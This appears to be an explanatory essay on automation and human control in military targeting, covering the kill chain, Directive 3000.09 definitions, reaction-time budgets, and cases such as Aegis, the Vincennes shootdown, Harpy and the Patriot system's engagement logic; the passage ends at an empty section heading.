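# Automation and human control in military targeting, with the Patriot air defence system as a case

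## The kill chain and three kinds of automation

Military targeting is the process of choosing what to attack, attacking it and checking the result. Machines have long done part of this work. In the Second World War, the Norden bombsight combined optics, a computer and an autopilot to fly bombers towards their targets, and during the Vietnam War, American bombs steered themselves onto bridges that people had chosen. In the 1980s, the United States fielded two defences that react to an incoming weapon faster than a person can: the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a radar-directed gun on ships, and the Army's Patriot, a ground-based missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both used to work at the Pentagon, recount this history in an October 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition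 Problem*. More recently, software has moved into the earlier stages of targeting, sifting intelligence and suggesting targets.

Armed forces still reserve some steps for people, usually including the decision to fire. How much control those people have depends on what they know when they decide and how long they have. Patriot is an unusually well-documented case. In 2003 Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, one British and one American, killing three aircrew, although the system had human operators throughout.

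### One target, six steps

American doctrine divides an attack into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Department of Defense (2018) set them out in its joint targeting manual, in the latest edition available to the public. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 but did not release it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (June 2026). The steps look different for a bunker than for a moving truck. For an air defence battery with an unknown aircraft flying towards it, they run roughly as follows.

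The battery finds the aircraft when its radar picks up an echo that stands out from those of hills, birds and weather. A computer sorts the echoes continuously. People decide beforehand where to place the radar and which sector to watch. The manual allows a result of "unknown" at this stage, and the search then continues.

Fixing the aircraft means establishing where it is and what it is. The computer works out position, height and speed and opens a track, the radar system's record of one moving object. It then classifies the kind of object from how it moves. A steep and very fast descent suggests a ballistic missile, while level flight at a few hundred metres a second suggests an aircraft. To find out whose aircraft it is, the battery uses IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio question that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft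 is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code. If there is no reply, the operator can ask a neighbouring unit or an air traffic controller, if there is time.

In the track step, the computer updates the record by matching each new echo to the right object, while the operator watches for tracks that jump, merge or vanish. If the radar loses the aircraft, the crew has to repeat the fix step, and sometimes the find step as well.

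The decision to attack comes in the target step. Someone checks that attacking the aircraft would comply with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are orders on when and against what a unit may fire. A battery might have orders to fire only at tracks that a higher headquarters has declared hostile, except in self-defence. Someone also estimates the harm to bystanders and makes sure friendly forces are out of the way. A person with engagement authority, the right to order fire, then approves or refuses the attack. A computer can rank the tracks by threat and calculate whether an interceptor can reach each one. It can also decide whether to attack if the crew has set it to do so.

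After the order to engage, the machine does nearly everything, including launching the interceptor and guiding it to the target. Under the manual, crews keep checking the target's identity during the engagement because new information may change the decision. They can act on that information only if the system has an abort command and the interceptor has not yet reached the target. Afterwards, the crew uses the radar to assess whether the target has broken into debris or is still flying, and a person or the computer decides whether to shoot again.

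In practice the steps overlap. When one platform carries both the sensor and the weapon, the Department of Defense expects finding and fixing to happen almost simultaneously, and the later steps to follow "with a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". An air defence battery is such a platform, so its crew cannot rely on the staff work that goes into a planned air strike.

### Decision support, target generation and autonomous engagement

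Automation can enter this chain at different points, and three kinds need separate names.

Decision support is software that gathers, sorts or displays information while a person picks the target and orders the attack. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir. It brings together data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship transponders and social media posts. Image-recognition models pick out vehicles and buildings, and language models search text for the names and whereabouts of hostile actors. Palantir says users can write their own rules for alerts and question the system in plain English. An analyst who receives an alert still has to decide whether the object on the screen is a target.

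In automated target generation, software proposes people, places or objects to attack, and a person approves or rejects them. In November 2023 the Israeli military described such a system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), which extracts recommended targets from intelligence for an analyst to check. The analyst starts with the system's recommendation and looks for reasons to doubt it.

Autonomous engagement means that a weapon, once activated, selects and attacks a target without a further human decision. The Navy's Close-In Weapon System does this when its crew switches it to automatic. Its radar picks up an incoming missile, its computer classifies the missile as a threat, and the gun fires.

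Horowitz and Kahn, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, treat software that recommends targets as decision support, not as a separate category of target generation. They stress that it is not a weapon, because people decide whether to proceed and then hand the target to whoever operates the weapon. This describes the procedure correctly, and it has a practical consequence. The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers only weapon systems, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes. It therefore applies to a ship's gun that defends its own crew but not to software that proposes hundreds of buildings for bombing. But grouping target generation with decision support obscures the fact that people who use target-generation software review a judgement instead of forming one.

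### How the boundaries blur

The faster proposals arrive, the less time a reviewer has for each one. Suppose one officer approves every proposal during an eight-hour shift. With 10 proposals the officer has 48 minutes for each, with 100 a little under five minutes, and with 1,000 about 29 seconds. A person still approves every attack, but the checks in the target step (law of war, rules of engagement, no-strike list, harm to civilians, position of friendly forces) do not fit into 29 seconds unless other people have already done them. In that time the officer can look at an image and a summary and press a key. Wood and colleagues list automation bias, the acceptance of a machine's output without the checking it needs, among the common objections to decision support. Haste makes this bias more likely because agreeing takes less time than investigating.

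A single product can span several categories. Lattice, a battle-management platform from the American company Anduril, merges data from thousands of sensors and ranks it by importance. It can recommend an action, such as sending a drone for a closer look, and pass tasks to the vehicles and weapons connected to it. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) uses Lattice to ask what would happen if an agent built on a large language model did this work. There is no public evidence that Lattice has such an agent at its core. In Davidovic's example, a commander tells the agent that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent chooses which sensors to use, notices that three cameras recorded a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothing, and gives an answer with a probability. It has decided what to look for and what the evidence means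 before any person sees the result. Davidovic concludes that human judgement in that part of the chain becomes ineffectual, and that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents for data fusion and battle management where lives are at stake.

One objection is that commanders have always relied on what their staff chose to show them. But a commander can question a staff officer, and can do something similar with software that answers questions. The value of the approval then depends on whether the commander can reach the underlying evidence in the time available, which can be measured for a given system. Davidovic's conclusion seems too strong for a planning cell that has a day, but it is much harder to reject when the commander has only a minute.

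### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop when the weapon cannot fire until that person acts, and on the loop when they watch and can intervene but the weapon can fire without their action. Air defence crews know this difference as two modes, semi-automatic and automatic, and Patriot has both. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

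If the operator does nothing because they are distracted, confused or cut off from headquarters, the battery holds fire in semi-automatic mode but fires in automatic mode. Hesitation in semi-automatic mode may therefore let an attack kill the people the battery protects, while in automatic mode it may let the battery kill a friendly aircrew. Engineers call the operator's work in automatic mode supervisory control, which means monitoring an automated process and stepping in when it goes wrong.

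The meanings of these phrases vary between documents. The Pentagon's unreleased doctrine of April 2026, as Bloomberg quotes it, describes systems in the loop as ones "in which a human initiates actions" and contrasts them with systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor. If software proposes a target and nothing fires until an officer approves it, the officer is in the loop by the usual definition. The doctrine's wording may exclude this case, because the software initiated the action by proposing the target.

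Engineers have long used finer scales. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, proposed ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person. Semi-automatic mode corresponds to level 5. Automatic mode corresponds only roughly to level 6, because the time for a veto in air defence depends on how soon the incoming object will arrive.

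A single scale rates the whole system at once, so it cannot show when a system automates its sensing completely but its decisions hardly at all. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. They rated each function from fully manual to fully automatic. The table applies these functions roughly to the kinds of automation described above.

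| Arrangement | Sensing | Analysis | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Machine | Machine and person | Person | Separate weapon, on a person's order |
| Automated target generation | Machine and human sources | Machine | Machine proposes, person approves | Separate weapon, on a person's order |
| Missile battery, semi-automatic mode | Machine | Machine | Machine proposes, person authorises | Machine |
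| Missile battery, automatic mode | Machine | Machine | Machine, unless a person vetoes | Machine |

The two missile battery rows differ in only one column. In both modes the computer has already classified the track, and the operator sees the result as a symbol on a display. If the classification is wrong, an operator in the loop authorises a shot on the same wrong information that would have triggered an automatic one. Moving a person from on the loop to in the loop adds a pause, which can prevent a mistake only if the operator has another way to identify the object.

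Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An operator who no longer classifies tracks by hand must instead notice when the computer has classified one wrongly. That may be harder, particularly if the computer is nearly always right.

### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

Most of the debate about autonomous weapons starts from American definitions. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapon systems, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only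 engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service describes semi-autonomous systems as having a human in the loop, operator-supervised systems as having a human on the loop, and unsupervised autonomous systems as having humans out of the loop.

Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on whether the weapon or its operator selects the targets. The Department of Defense defines target selection as the identification of an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who sends missiles at a column of vehicles and lets them divide the vehicles among themselves is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator sets the same missiles to attack any tank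 of a certain model that they encounter, the missiles select the targets, and the weapon is autonomous.

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer itself to impact. The operator has to decide only which target to attack. Homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on. The category thus depends partly on tactics, because the same missile fired carelessly into crowded airspace may home in on a target that nobody chose.

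The 2023 version of the directive changed the 2012 version's "human operator" to "operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the deletion but added that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change matters less than it might seem. The wording may change again, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*.

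In November 2026, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) still used the 2023 American directive as its model of what it calls the standard view. It compares this view with more demanding definitions, such as the British Ministry of Defence's 2017 description of autonomous systems as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The American definition depends on what a person does after activation, whereas the British one depends on what the machine can understand. Missile interceptors, anti-radiation missiles (which home on radar emissions) and landmines all satisfy the American definition, though the directive excludes mines from its scope. No weapon in 2017 satisfied the British one, so the ministry could state in the same document that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood think the definition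 served that political purpose. A later British publication softened the definition.

Lundgren and Wood also criticise the American wording, which, read literally, covers combat dogs and arguably soldiers. They would prefer a base definition to which users add whatever details they need. For air defence, the American wording is still more useful than the British. It classes Patriot in automatic mode as an autonomous weapon, which the British definition would have excluded, and it focuses analysis on the operator's role.

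### A time budget

Speed is the usual reason for giving the decision to a machine. In a hypothetical example, a radar detects an object 60 km away, heading straight for the battery at constant speed. Classification and the interceptor's flight together take 30 seconds. The time left for a decision is 60 km divided by the object's speed, minus 30 seconds.

An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 60 km in 240 seconds, which leaves the operator 210 seconds to decide. A ballistic missile at 1,500 metres a second covers the same distance in 40 seconds, which leaves 10. With 210 seconds, the operator can repeat the IFF query, call headquarters and ask whether anyone is missing an aircraft, but 10 seconds is only enough to read the display and react.

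These numbers are generous because they assume interception at the battery itself. If the crew wants to destroy the object at least 15 km away, the margin falls to 150 seconds for the aircraft and zero for the missile. If ten aircraft arrive together, a single operator has 21 seconds for each, even with the full 210. Better radar helps proportionally more against fast objects. Detection at 90 km instead of 60 raises the margin for the missile from 10 seconds to 30.

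The example also shows why classification matters. A crew that mistakes an aircraft for a missile will act as quickly as a missile would require, and may fire on the aircraft when there were minutes to check what it was.

Jones, Kress and colleagues carried out a fuller version of this exercise at the US Naval Postgraduate School in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (2020). They divided the time that an incoming threat allows among the steps of the kill chain and simulated engagements under increasing stress. People made the decisions in the low-stress scenario, software assisted them in the moderate ones, and the high-stress scenario was fully automatic. The results depend on the assumed human decision times, which the team listed as one of the subjects for further work.

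When time is short, people still take part in the decision, but they do so earlier. For targets that must be engaged quickly, the Department of Defense advises commanders to do "as much coordination and decision making as possible in advance". In air defence, this means that before anything appears on the radar, people choose the weapon's mode, the rules of engagement and the area in which it may fire.

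## Weapons that fire on their own and the limits built into them

Weapons that complete an attack without a further order have existed for about eighty years. In 1945 the US Navy used the SWOD-9 Bat, a glide bomb that steered itself onto ships by radar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls it the first autonomous weapon of its kind used in combat (CNAS, 2021). During the same war, Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory developed the Mark 56, the first automatic air defence system. Later air defences work on the same principle.

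Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) studied how common such weapons are in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017). They collected public information on 381 military systems from twelve large arms-producing countries, looked for at least three independent sources on each system, and graded the reliability of what they found. They left out most guided missiles and torpedoes because covering them would have required a separate study.

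Software did some or all of the target finding and selection in 154 of the 381 systems. Of these, 49 could attack without a person's direct involvement, and in 50 a person decided whether to fire. Another 31, mostly air defences, helped an operator choose targets, but SIPRI could not establish whether they could also fire on their own. The number that could do so was therefore between 49 and 80. The remaining 24 were surveillance systems, almost all unarmed. Most of the 49 protect ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. SIPRI found that at least 89 countries owned automatic air defences.

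Two later surveys cover fewer weapons in more depth, though neither updates SIPRI's overall count. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, described 28 air defence systems that at least sixty countries have operated. Of these, 11 are short-range, 11 cover a wider area and six defend against ballistic missiles. They relied on manufacturers' brochures, defence ministries, think tanks and the press, and warn that some of this material is vague or contradictory. The material also leaves out the rules of engagement, so the catalogue describes what a weapon can do but seldom how crews use it. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, did the same for 24 loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and dive onto a target.

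### Ship guns, base guns, tanks and Iron Dome

In 1967 Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with missiles that flew low over the water. Navies concluded that their existing defences reacted too slowly. The United States responded with Phalanx, the Close-In Weapon System, which entered service in 1980. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a text on US Navy equipment, describes it as the final defence against cruise missiles that get past a ship's other weapons. Phalanx works almost independently of the rest of the ship.

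The Phalanx computer checks whether an object on its radar is getting closer, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects heading for the ship at speeds within a range the crew can adjust. None of these checks establishes what the object is or whose it is. Guns of this kind seldom have IFF, according to SIPRI, so a friendly jet flying fast and straight at the ship could pass all three.

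The land version of Phalanx, Centurion C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), protects bases. Phalanx can also fire at small fast boats when used at sea, but C-RAM engages only projectiles in the air. SIPRI thinks this is because the risk of hitting the wrong thing is greater on land. Shells that miss also fall to the ground, and British doctrine describes land-based Phalanx guns as firing rounds that self-destruct.

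Trophy, an Israeli system, protects tanks by detecting incoming rockets and anti-tank missiles with radar and firing a countermeasure before they arrive. SIPRI found 17 designs of this type worldwide, seven of them in use, and all 17 could carry out the whole sequence without a person. A defence that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from 10 metres. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, so a request for permission would use up most of the 300 milliseconds. The crew controls the system only by switching it on and off. Many of these systems use explosive countermeasures, which endanger anyone standing near the tank. Israel used Trophy in Gaza in 2014, reportedly without civilian casualties.

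Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, covers towns and has more time. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land. If a rocket will miss everything of value, the computer can recommend letting it fall, which saves an interceptor. Iron Dome can run with a person in the loop or on the loop, depending on the threat and how close it is.

### Aegis and its doctrine statements

Aegis is the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. It handles far more situations than Phalanx, from a single unidentified aircraft to a mass missile attack, so its crew has more to decide in advance. Its main radar searches for targets, tracks them and guides missiles at the same time, and can follow more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*. A component called Command and Decision merges reports from several sensors into one file of tracks. According to NAVSEA,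 the Navy's engineering command, operators then select a weapon, and the Weapon Control System calculates when to fire and where the missile will meet its target.

The crew can automate parts of this sequence with doctrine statements, which are rules they enter into the computer. *Fire Control Systems*, a text on the Navy's shipboard weapons, describes these rules as defining "automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions". They control the radar as well as the choice and firing of weapons.

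Suppose a ship's crew expects low-flying missiles from the north. They might write a statement that covers any track approaching from the northern half of the compass, within 25 km, below 100 metres, faster than 250 metres a second, and with no friendly IFF reply. An airliner at 10,000 metres is too high to match, and a helicopter is too slow. A low-flying missile from the north at 300 metres a second meets every condition and would cover the 25 km in 83 seconds. But a friendly fighter returning low and fast from the north with a broken transponder also meets them. The statement may be sound when the crew writes it and the area is empty, but dangerous two hours later when a carrier's aircraft are returning.

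The mode determines how much the computer does once a track meets the conditions. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the first American policy on autonomous weapons, lists four modes in *Army of None* (2018). In manual mode, a person carries out each engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the computer prepares the shot for tracks that meet a doctrine statement, and a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the preparation, but a person must still act before the missile leaves. In auto-special, the only mode that puts the crew on the loop, the ship fires at every track that meets the statement unless someone stops it. SIPRI reports that the Navy reserves fully automatic operation for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

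Separate procedures govern whether any weapon can fire. The Navy distinguishes several weapon postures. *Weapon Posture 1*, a page hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes one in which the crew has installed the mechanical or electrical firing devices. The commander may then have the fire control system set to track and engage automatically, but no weapon can fire until operators take further steps.

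An officer can write a doctrine statement calmly, hours before an attack, and have other officers check it, but no one can check it against an aircraft that has not yet taken off.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship fired on the order of its captain, Will Rogers, rather than automatically. The crew had mistaken the airliner, an Airbus A300, for an attacking Iranian F-14 fighter.

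American ships were in the Persian Gulf to protect oil tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew had watched the jet approach, and the captain had decided not to engage. Afterwards the Navy loosened its rules of engagement and told captains that their first duty was the safety of their ships. On the morning of the shootdown, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both airliners and military aircraft.

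The airliner appeared on radar at 10:47, and Rogers decided to fire at 10:51. Bode and Watts (2021) reconstruct those four minutes in *Meaning-less Human Control*, drawing on the Pentagon's inquiry and later studies. Aegis showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew told Rogers it was descending towards the ship. The air defence officer could have checked the altitude on the display but did not. The crew sent warnings on military and civilian channels and took the silence as a sign of hostility, though the pilot was probably not listening to those channels.

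One source of the mistake was the way Aegis numbered aircraft. It first labelled the airliner track 4474, then automatically changed this to 4131 to match the number used by a nearby frigate, USS Sides. It gave 4474 to an American A-6 that was landing on a carrier far away. Rogers did not know about the change. Anyone who asked about 4474 could therefore get correct data about the A-6, which was descending to land, instead of the airliner.

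The Pentagon concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. The system could not tell one type of aircraft from another, so its operators had to make that judgement. The inquiry found that combat stress was probably a factor, and the Navy began seven years of research that led to changes in the displays. SIPRI concludes from the case that human supervision does not guarantee reliable use, particularly when the crew lacks training or the display is too complicated for an emergency.

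An essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence journal, argues that having a human in the loop is sometimes worse than having none, and gives ship self-defence as an example. This is plausible when a missile is a few seconds away. Flight 655 supports the argument only in part. A doctrine statement limited to low, fast objects would not have covered a climbing airliner, so a ship firing only under that rule would not have shot it down. But the rule would not have stopped Rogers from ordering the shot himself, because it limits only automatic fire.

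The Sides, which did not have Aegis, received the same radar data as the Vincennes over a data link. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter and did not fire. Its specialists recognised the civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes launched. Both ships had a person in the loop, but they reached opposite decisions from the same data. The crews differed in what they believed before the aircraft appeared and in whether they were already fighting.

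### The limits one by one

Designers and commanders use a few limits to keep automatic weapons from firing at the wrong targets. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that design largely determines the conditions for oversight before a weapon reaches its users. That is true of sensors and displays, but crews adjust many of the limits for each mission, and how good those settings are depends on what the crews know that day.

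The most common limit is on the type of target. Recognition software compares what the sensor detects with a stored library and ignores everything that does not match. Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile can search an area for armoured vehicles, and it reportedly rejects cars, buses and buildings by their radar image. This prevents attacks on the wrong class of object, but the software cannot tell whether a tank crew is trying to surrender or whether civilians are sheltering beside the tank. SIPRI reports that recognition software makes many more false detections in bad weather and against a cluttered background.

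Limits on sector and altitude confine the weapon to a block of space. Before launching Brimstone, the operator marks the area in which it may attack and judges whether friendly forces or civilians might be inside. Operators can set similar zones and altitudes for Norway's Naval Strike Missile and in Aegis doctrine statements. These limits stop a weapon from attacking something outside the permitted space that looks like a valid target. They depend on the area not changing after the operator checks it.

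Time limits can restrict how early or how late in its flight a weapon attacks. Brimstone's operator can set a minimum flight time so that the missile does not attack anything near the launcher, where friendly troops are likely to be. A loitering munition that finds no target usually destroys itself when its time runs out. The Israeli Harpy NG can circle for nine hours, and in that time a radar could be moved next to a hospital. For supervised weapons, the equivalent limit is how long the crew leaves automatic mode on. Bode and Watts point out that the surroundings may change between switching it on and the next human decision.

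Crews can learn their surroundings more easily when their weapon stays in one place. The crew of a C-RAM gun can map the roads, villages and flight paths around its base and mark the directions in which it must not shoot. The danger zone around a ship or tank moves with it. The Vincennes had sailed close to an airfield, and the Pentagon inquiry found that this cancelled the benefit of its long-range radar, which was meant to give the crew time to think.

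Safe corridors protect aircraft that keep to their flight plans. Operators of air defences such as Iron Dome generally load the flight paths of airliners and friendly military aircraft into the system, and the computer marks the remaining airspace as safe to fire into. Aircraft that are late, diverted or damaged may lose this protection, and someone has to keep the data current. Flight 655 was flying along a recognised airway, but this did not protect it, because a person, not an automatic rule, had singled it out.

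Firing keys and passwords prevent accidental or unauthorised shots. The Navy's ships have firing devices for this purpose, and the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, has a mode in which the operator must enter a password before it can shoot. Once someone has turned the key or typed the password, however, the lock does not stop the weapon from firing at the wrong target.

The last limit is the order to stop. A hold-fire command prevents the next shot, while an abort command ends an attack already under way. Guns allow only the hold-fire command. Goalkeeper, a Dutch system similar to Phalanx, fires 4,200 rounds a minute, or 70 a second, so it fires 140 rounds if the operator takes two seconds to react. Attacks by missiles and loitering munitions can also be aborted. The operator of a Harop, another Israeli loitering munition, can call off its dive until a few seconds before impact and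 send it back to circling, but only if the radio link works and the operator has noticed the mistake. When Trophy protects an unmanned vehicle, it shuts down if the link to its operator fails, which leaves the vehicle exposed but makes the people around it safer.

### Harpy, the contested exception

Israel developed Harpy to attack radars after the 1982 war in Lebanon, in which Israeli forces had destroyed air defences with decoy drones and anti-radiation missiles. Before launch, the crew chooses the area in which Harpy may attack. Harpy flies there, switches on a receiver that detects radar emissions, and dives onto a radar that matches its instructions. The original model does not let a person approve the target.

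Germany, Britain and the United States all started work on loitering munitions that could attack without approval, and all three cancelled their programmes. SIPRI cites technical problems, cost and the controversy over automatic targeting as reasons. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it could not control at all times. In 2017 SIPRI found only four loitering munitions in service that could find and attack targets entirely by themselves. All four were Israeli, and three also had a mode with a person in the loop. Azerbaijan reportedly used that mode when it attacked Armenian forces with the Harop in 2016.

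Even so, Israel has exported Harpy and similar weapons to many countries. These weapons have been accepted partly because military radars are easy to recognise and civilians seldom use equipment that emits similar signals. But a radar signal does not show who else is nearby, and no person checks the area before the weapon dives.

### Testing the usual explanation

The usual explanation for why armed forces accept automatic fire in some weapons is that these weapons are defensive, they target objects and not people, a person would be too slow, and the user controls the area. The table compares six weapons on these points.

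| Weapon | Defensive? | Aimed at objects? | Person too slow? | Controlled area? | Person's role in reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Switches it on and supervises |
| Trophy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Switches it on |
| Iron Dome | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Mostly | Authorises or supervises |
| Super aEgis II sentry gun | Yes | No | No | Yes | Authorises each shot |
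| Harpy | No | Yes | No | No | Chooses the area before launch |
| Brimstone, searching an area | No | Yes | No | No | Chooses the area before launch |

The sentry gun guards a fixed place such as an air base, so it is as defensive as Phalanx and its surroundings are better controlled. Its manufacturer, DODAAM, designed it to carry out the whole process, from detection to firing, without an operator. DODAAM added modes that keep a person involved after prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. According to the company, every customer has set the gun to wait for an operator before firing. A defensive role and a controlled area were therefore not enough for customers to let it fire on its own. The gun detects people by heat and movement and cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and there is usually time to call out a warning before firing.

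Armed forces do not require a controlled area for weapons that fire on their own, since they use Trophy on tanks that fight in streets. Their use of Harpy and Brimstone shows that they do not always limit such weapons to defence or urgent situations either. All the weapons in the table that fire without approval are aimed at objects. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, finds the same pattern historically in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2021). Autonomy was first used against objects in simple settings at sea and in the air, with landmines as an exception. Armies accepted mines that kill people for most of the twentieth century, and most countries have since banned them.

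The distinction between objects and people as targets concerns what a sensor recognises, so a weapon aimed only at objects may still kill people whom nobody chose as targets, such as a radar's crew or an aircraft's passengers. An incoming rocket or cruise missile carries no one, which makes it a much safer target for automatic fire than an aircraft.

Scharre considers supervision the more important difference. In remarks the U.S. Army published as *Critical thinking with Paul Scharre*, he rejects the argument that ships with Aegis already set a precedent for robots that hunt. He says the true equivalent would be to switch an Aegis ship to auto-special, point it at enemy territory and send the whole crew ashore. A crew that stays aboard can notice that something has gone wrong and stop the next shot, but nobody can do that for Harpy after it is launched in its automatic mode.

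The main dispute is over how much such supervision is worth. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots judged that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful human control, because they work within tight settings, target munitions and allow a person to override them. Bode and Watts disagree. In automatic mode, five short-range systems in their catalogue, including Goalkeeper and the French Crotale, fire about six seconds after detecting a target. They argue that nobody can deliberate in six seconds and that decades of such weapons have made a minimal human role seem normal.

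The reaction-time figure is good evidence against the idea that an operator reviews each automatic shot. It is weaker evidence about other situations, because it measures how fast a weapon can react, not how long a crew has to decide. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, had four minutes. With the fastest weapons, whether decisions made in advance are adequate depends on how well people can predict what will come within range.

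The usual explanation leaves out the importance of range. Goalkeeper reaches about 2 km. Few friendly or civilian aircraft fly straight at a warship at high speed within that distance, so a crude test of speed and direction rarely selects one by mistake. An area defence system such as Patriot reaches much further, into airspace that airliners and friendly pilots use every day.

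## How Patriot got its automatic mode, from the 1970s to 2002

The US Army designed Patriot to defend troops and bases in Europe against Soviet aircraft, and first fielded it in January 1984. The system had an automatic mode, but the Army at first told crews not to use it. Within a decade units were relying on that mode, mainly because Patriot was by then also meant to shoot down ballistic missiles.

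### The battery and its crew

The U.S. Army field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) describes the parts of a firing battery, Patriot's basic unit. One radar searches the sky, tracks targets and guides the missiles, work that took nine radars in other systems. Its antenna does not rotate. The crew points it towards the sector from which they expect an attack, and the radar steers its beam electronically. Up to eight launchers, each with four missiles, stand between 120 metres and a kilometre from the radar, and nobody works at the radar or the launchers during a battle.

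The crew sits in the engagement control station, a truck-mounted shelter that also holds the battery's main computer. An officer and an enlisted soldier each have a console, and a third soldier runs the communications. One console operator starts and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure the battery does not fire at friendly aircraft.

A battalion normally has six batteries. Its command post, the information and coordination central, looks much like a control station inside but has no radar. Two people run its consoles, and the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System* calls them the tactical director and the tactical director assistant. They see the tracks from all the batteries, settle disagreements about a track's identity, and can order a battery to fire. The battalion takes orders from a brigade or from an Air Force control centre.

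### One track from detection to launch

Suppose the radar detects an unknown aircraft flying towards an air base the battery defends. According to the 1987 manual, the computer handles it much the same way in both modes until launch.

Once the radar has a steady track, the computer identifies the aircraft by adding points for friendly signs, such as flying along a safe corridor, and subtracting them for hostile ones, such as jamming the radar or entering a prohibited zone. Every few seconds it updates the total and labels the track a friend, an assumed friend, an unknown or a hostile. The computer has separate point values for peacetime, heightened alert and war, so the same flight path may score differently when the alert level changes. Operators can overrule the label. A correct reply to the secure military IFF code makes the track a "true friend" whatever its score.

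Whether the computer may fire depends on both the track's label and the weapons control status, which higher headquarters sets for the whole area or for particular blocks of airspace. Under "weapons free" the computer may automatically engage both hostile and unknown tracks, under "weapons tight" only hostile ones, and under "weapons hold" none.

The computer then works out how urgent the threat is. If the aircraft is 200 seconds from the base and an interceptor would need 60 seconds to reach it there, the battery has 140 seconds left to launch. The computer queues all the eligible tracks, mainly by the importance of what they threaten and the time left.

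In semi-automatic mode, the display counts down to the moment when an interceptor would have a good chance of hitting, and the operator should press the engage button when the count reaches zero. In automatic mode, a track must stay in the queue for a minimum period, called the operator override time, before the computer launches. This gives the crew time to look at the track and stop the launch. Crews can set the period anywhere from 0 to 30 seconds, and at zero they have no guaranteed time to intervene.

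Just before launch, the computer sends a last IFF query. A correct secure reply cancels the shot, and a reply to one of the less secure codes puts it on hold. If the battery's IFF equipment is not working, the computer skips this check. After launch, operators can still abort the missile in flight. The manual also describes a cruder method, switching off the radar, which destroys every missile the battery has in the air.

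### The Safeguard inheritance

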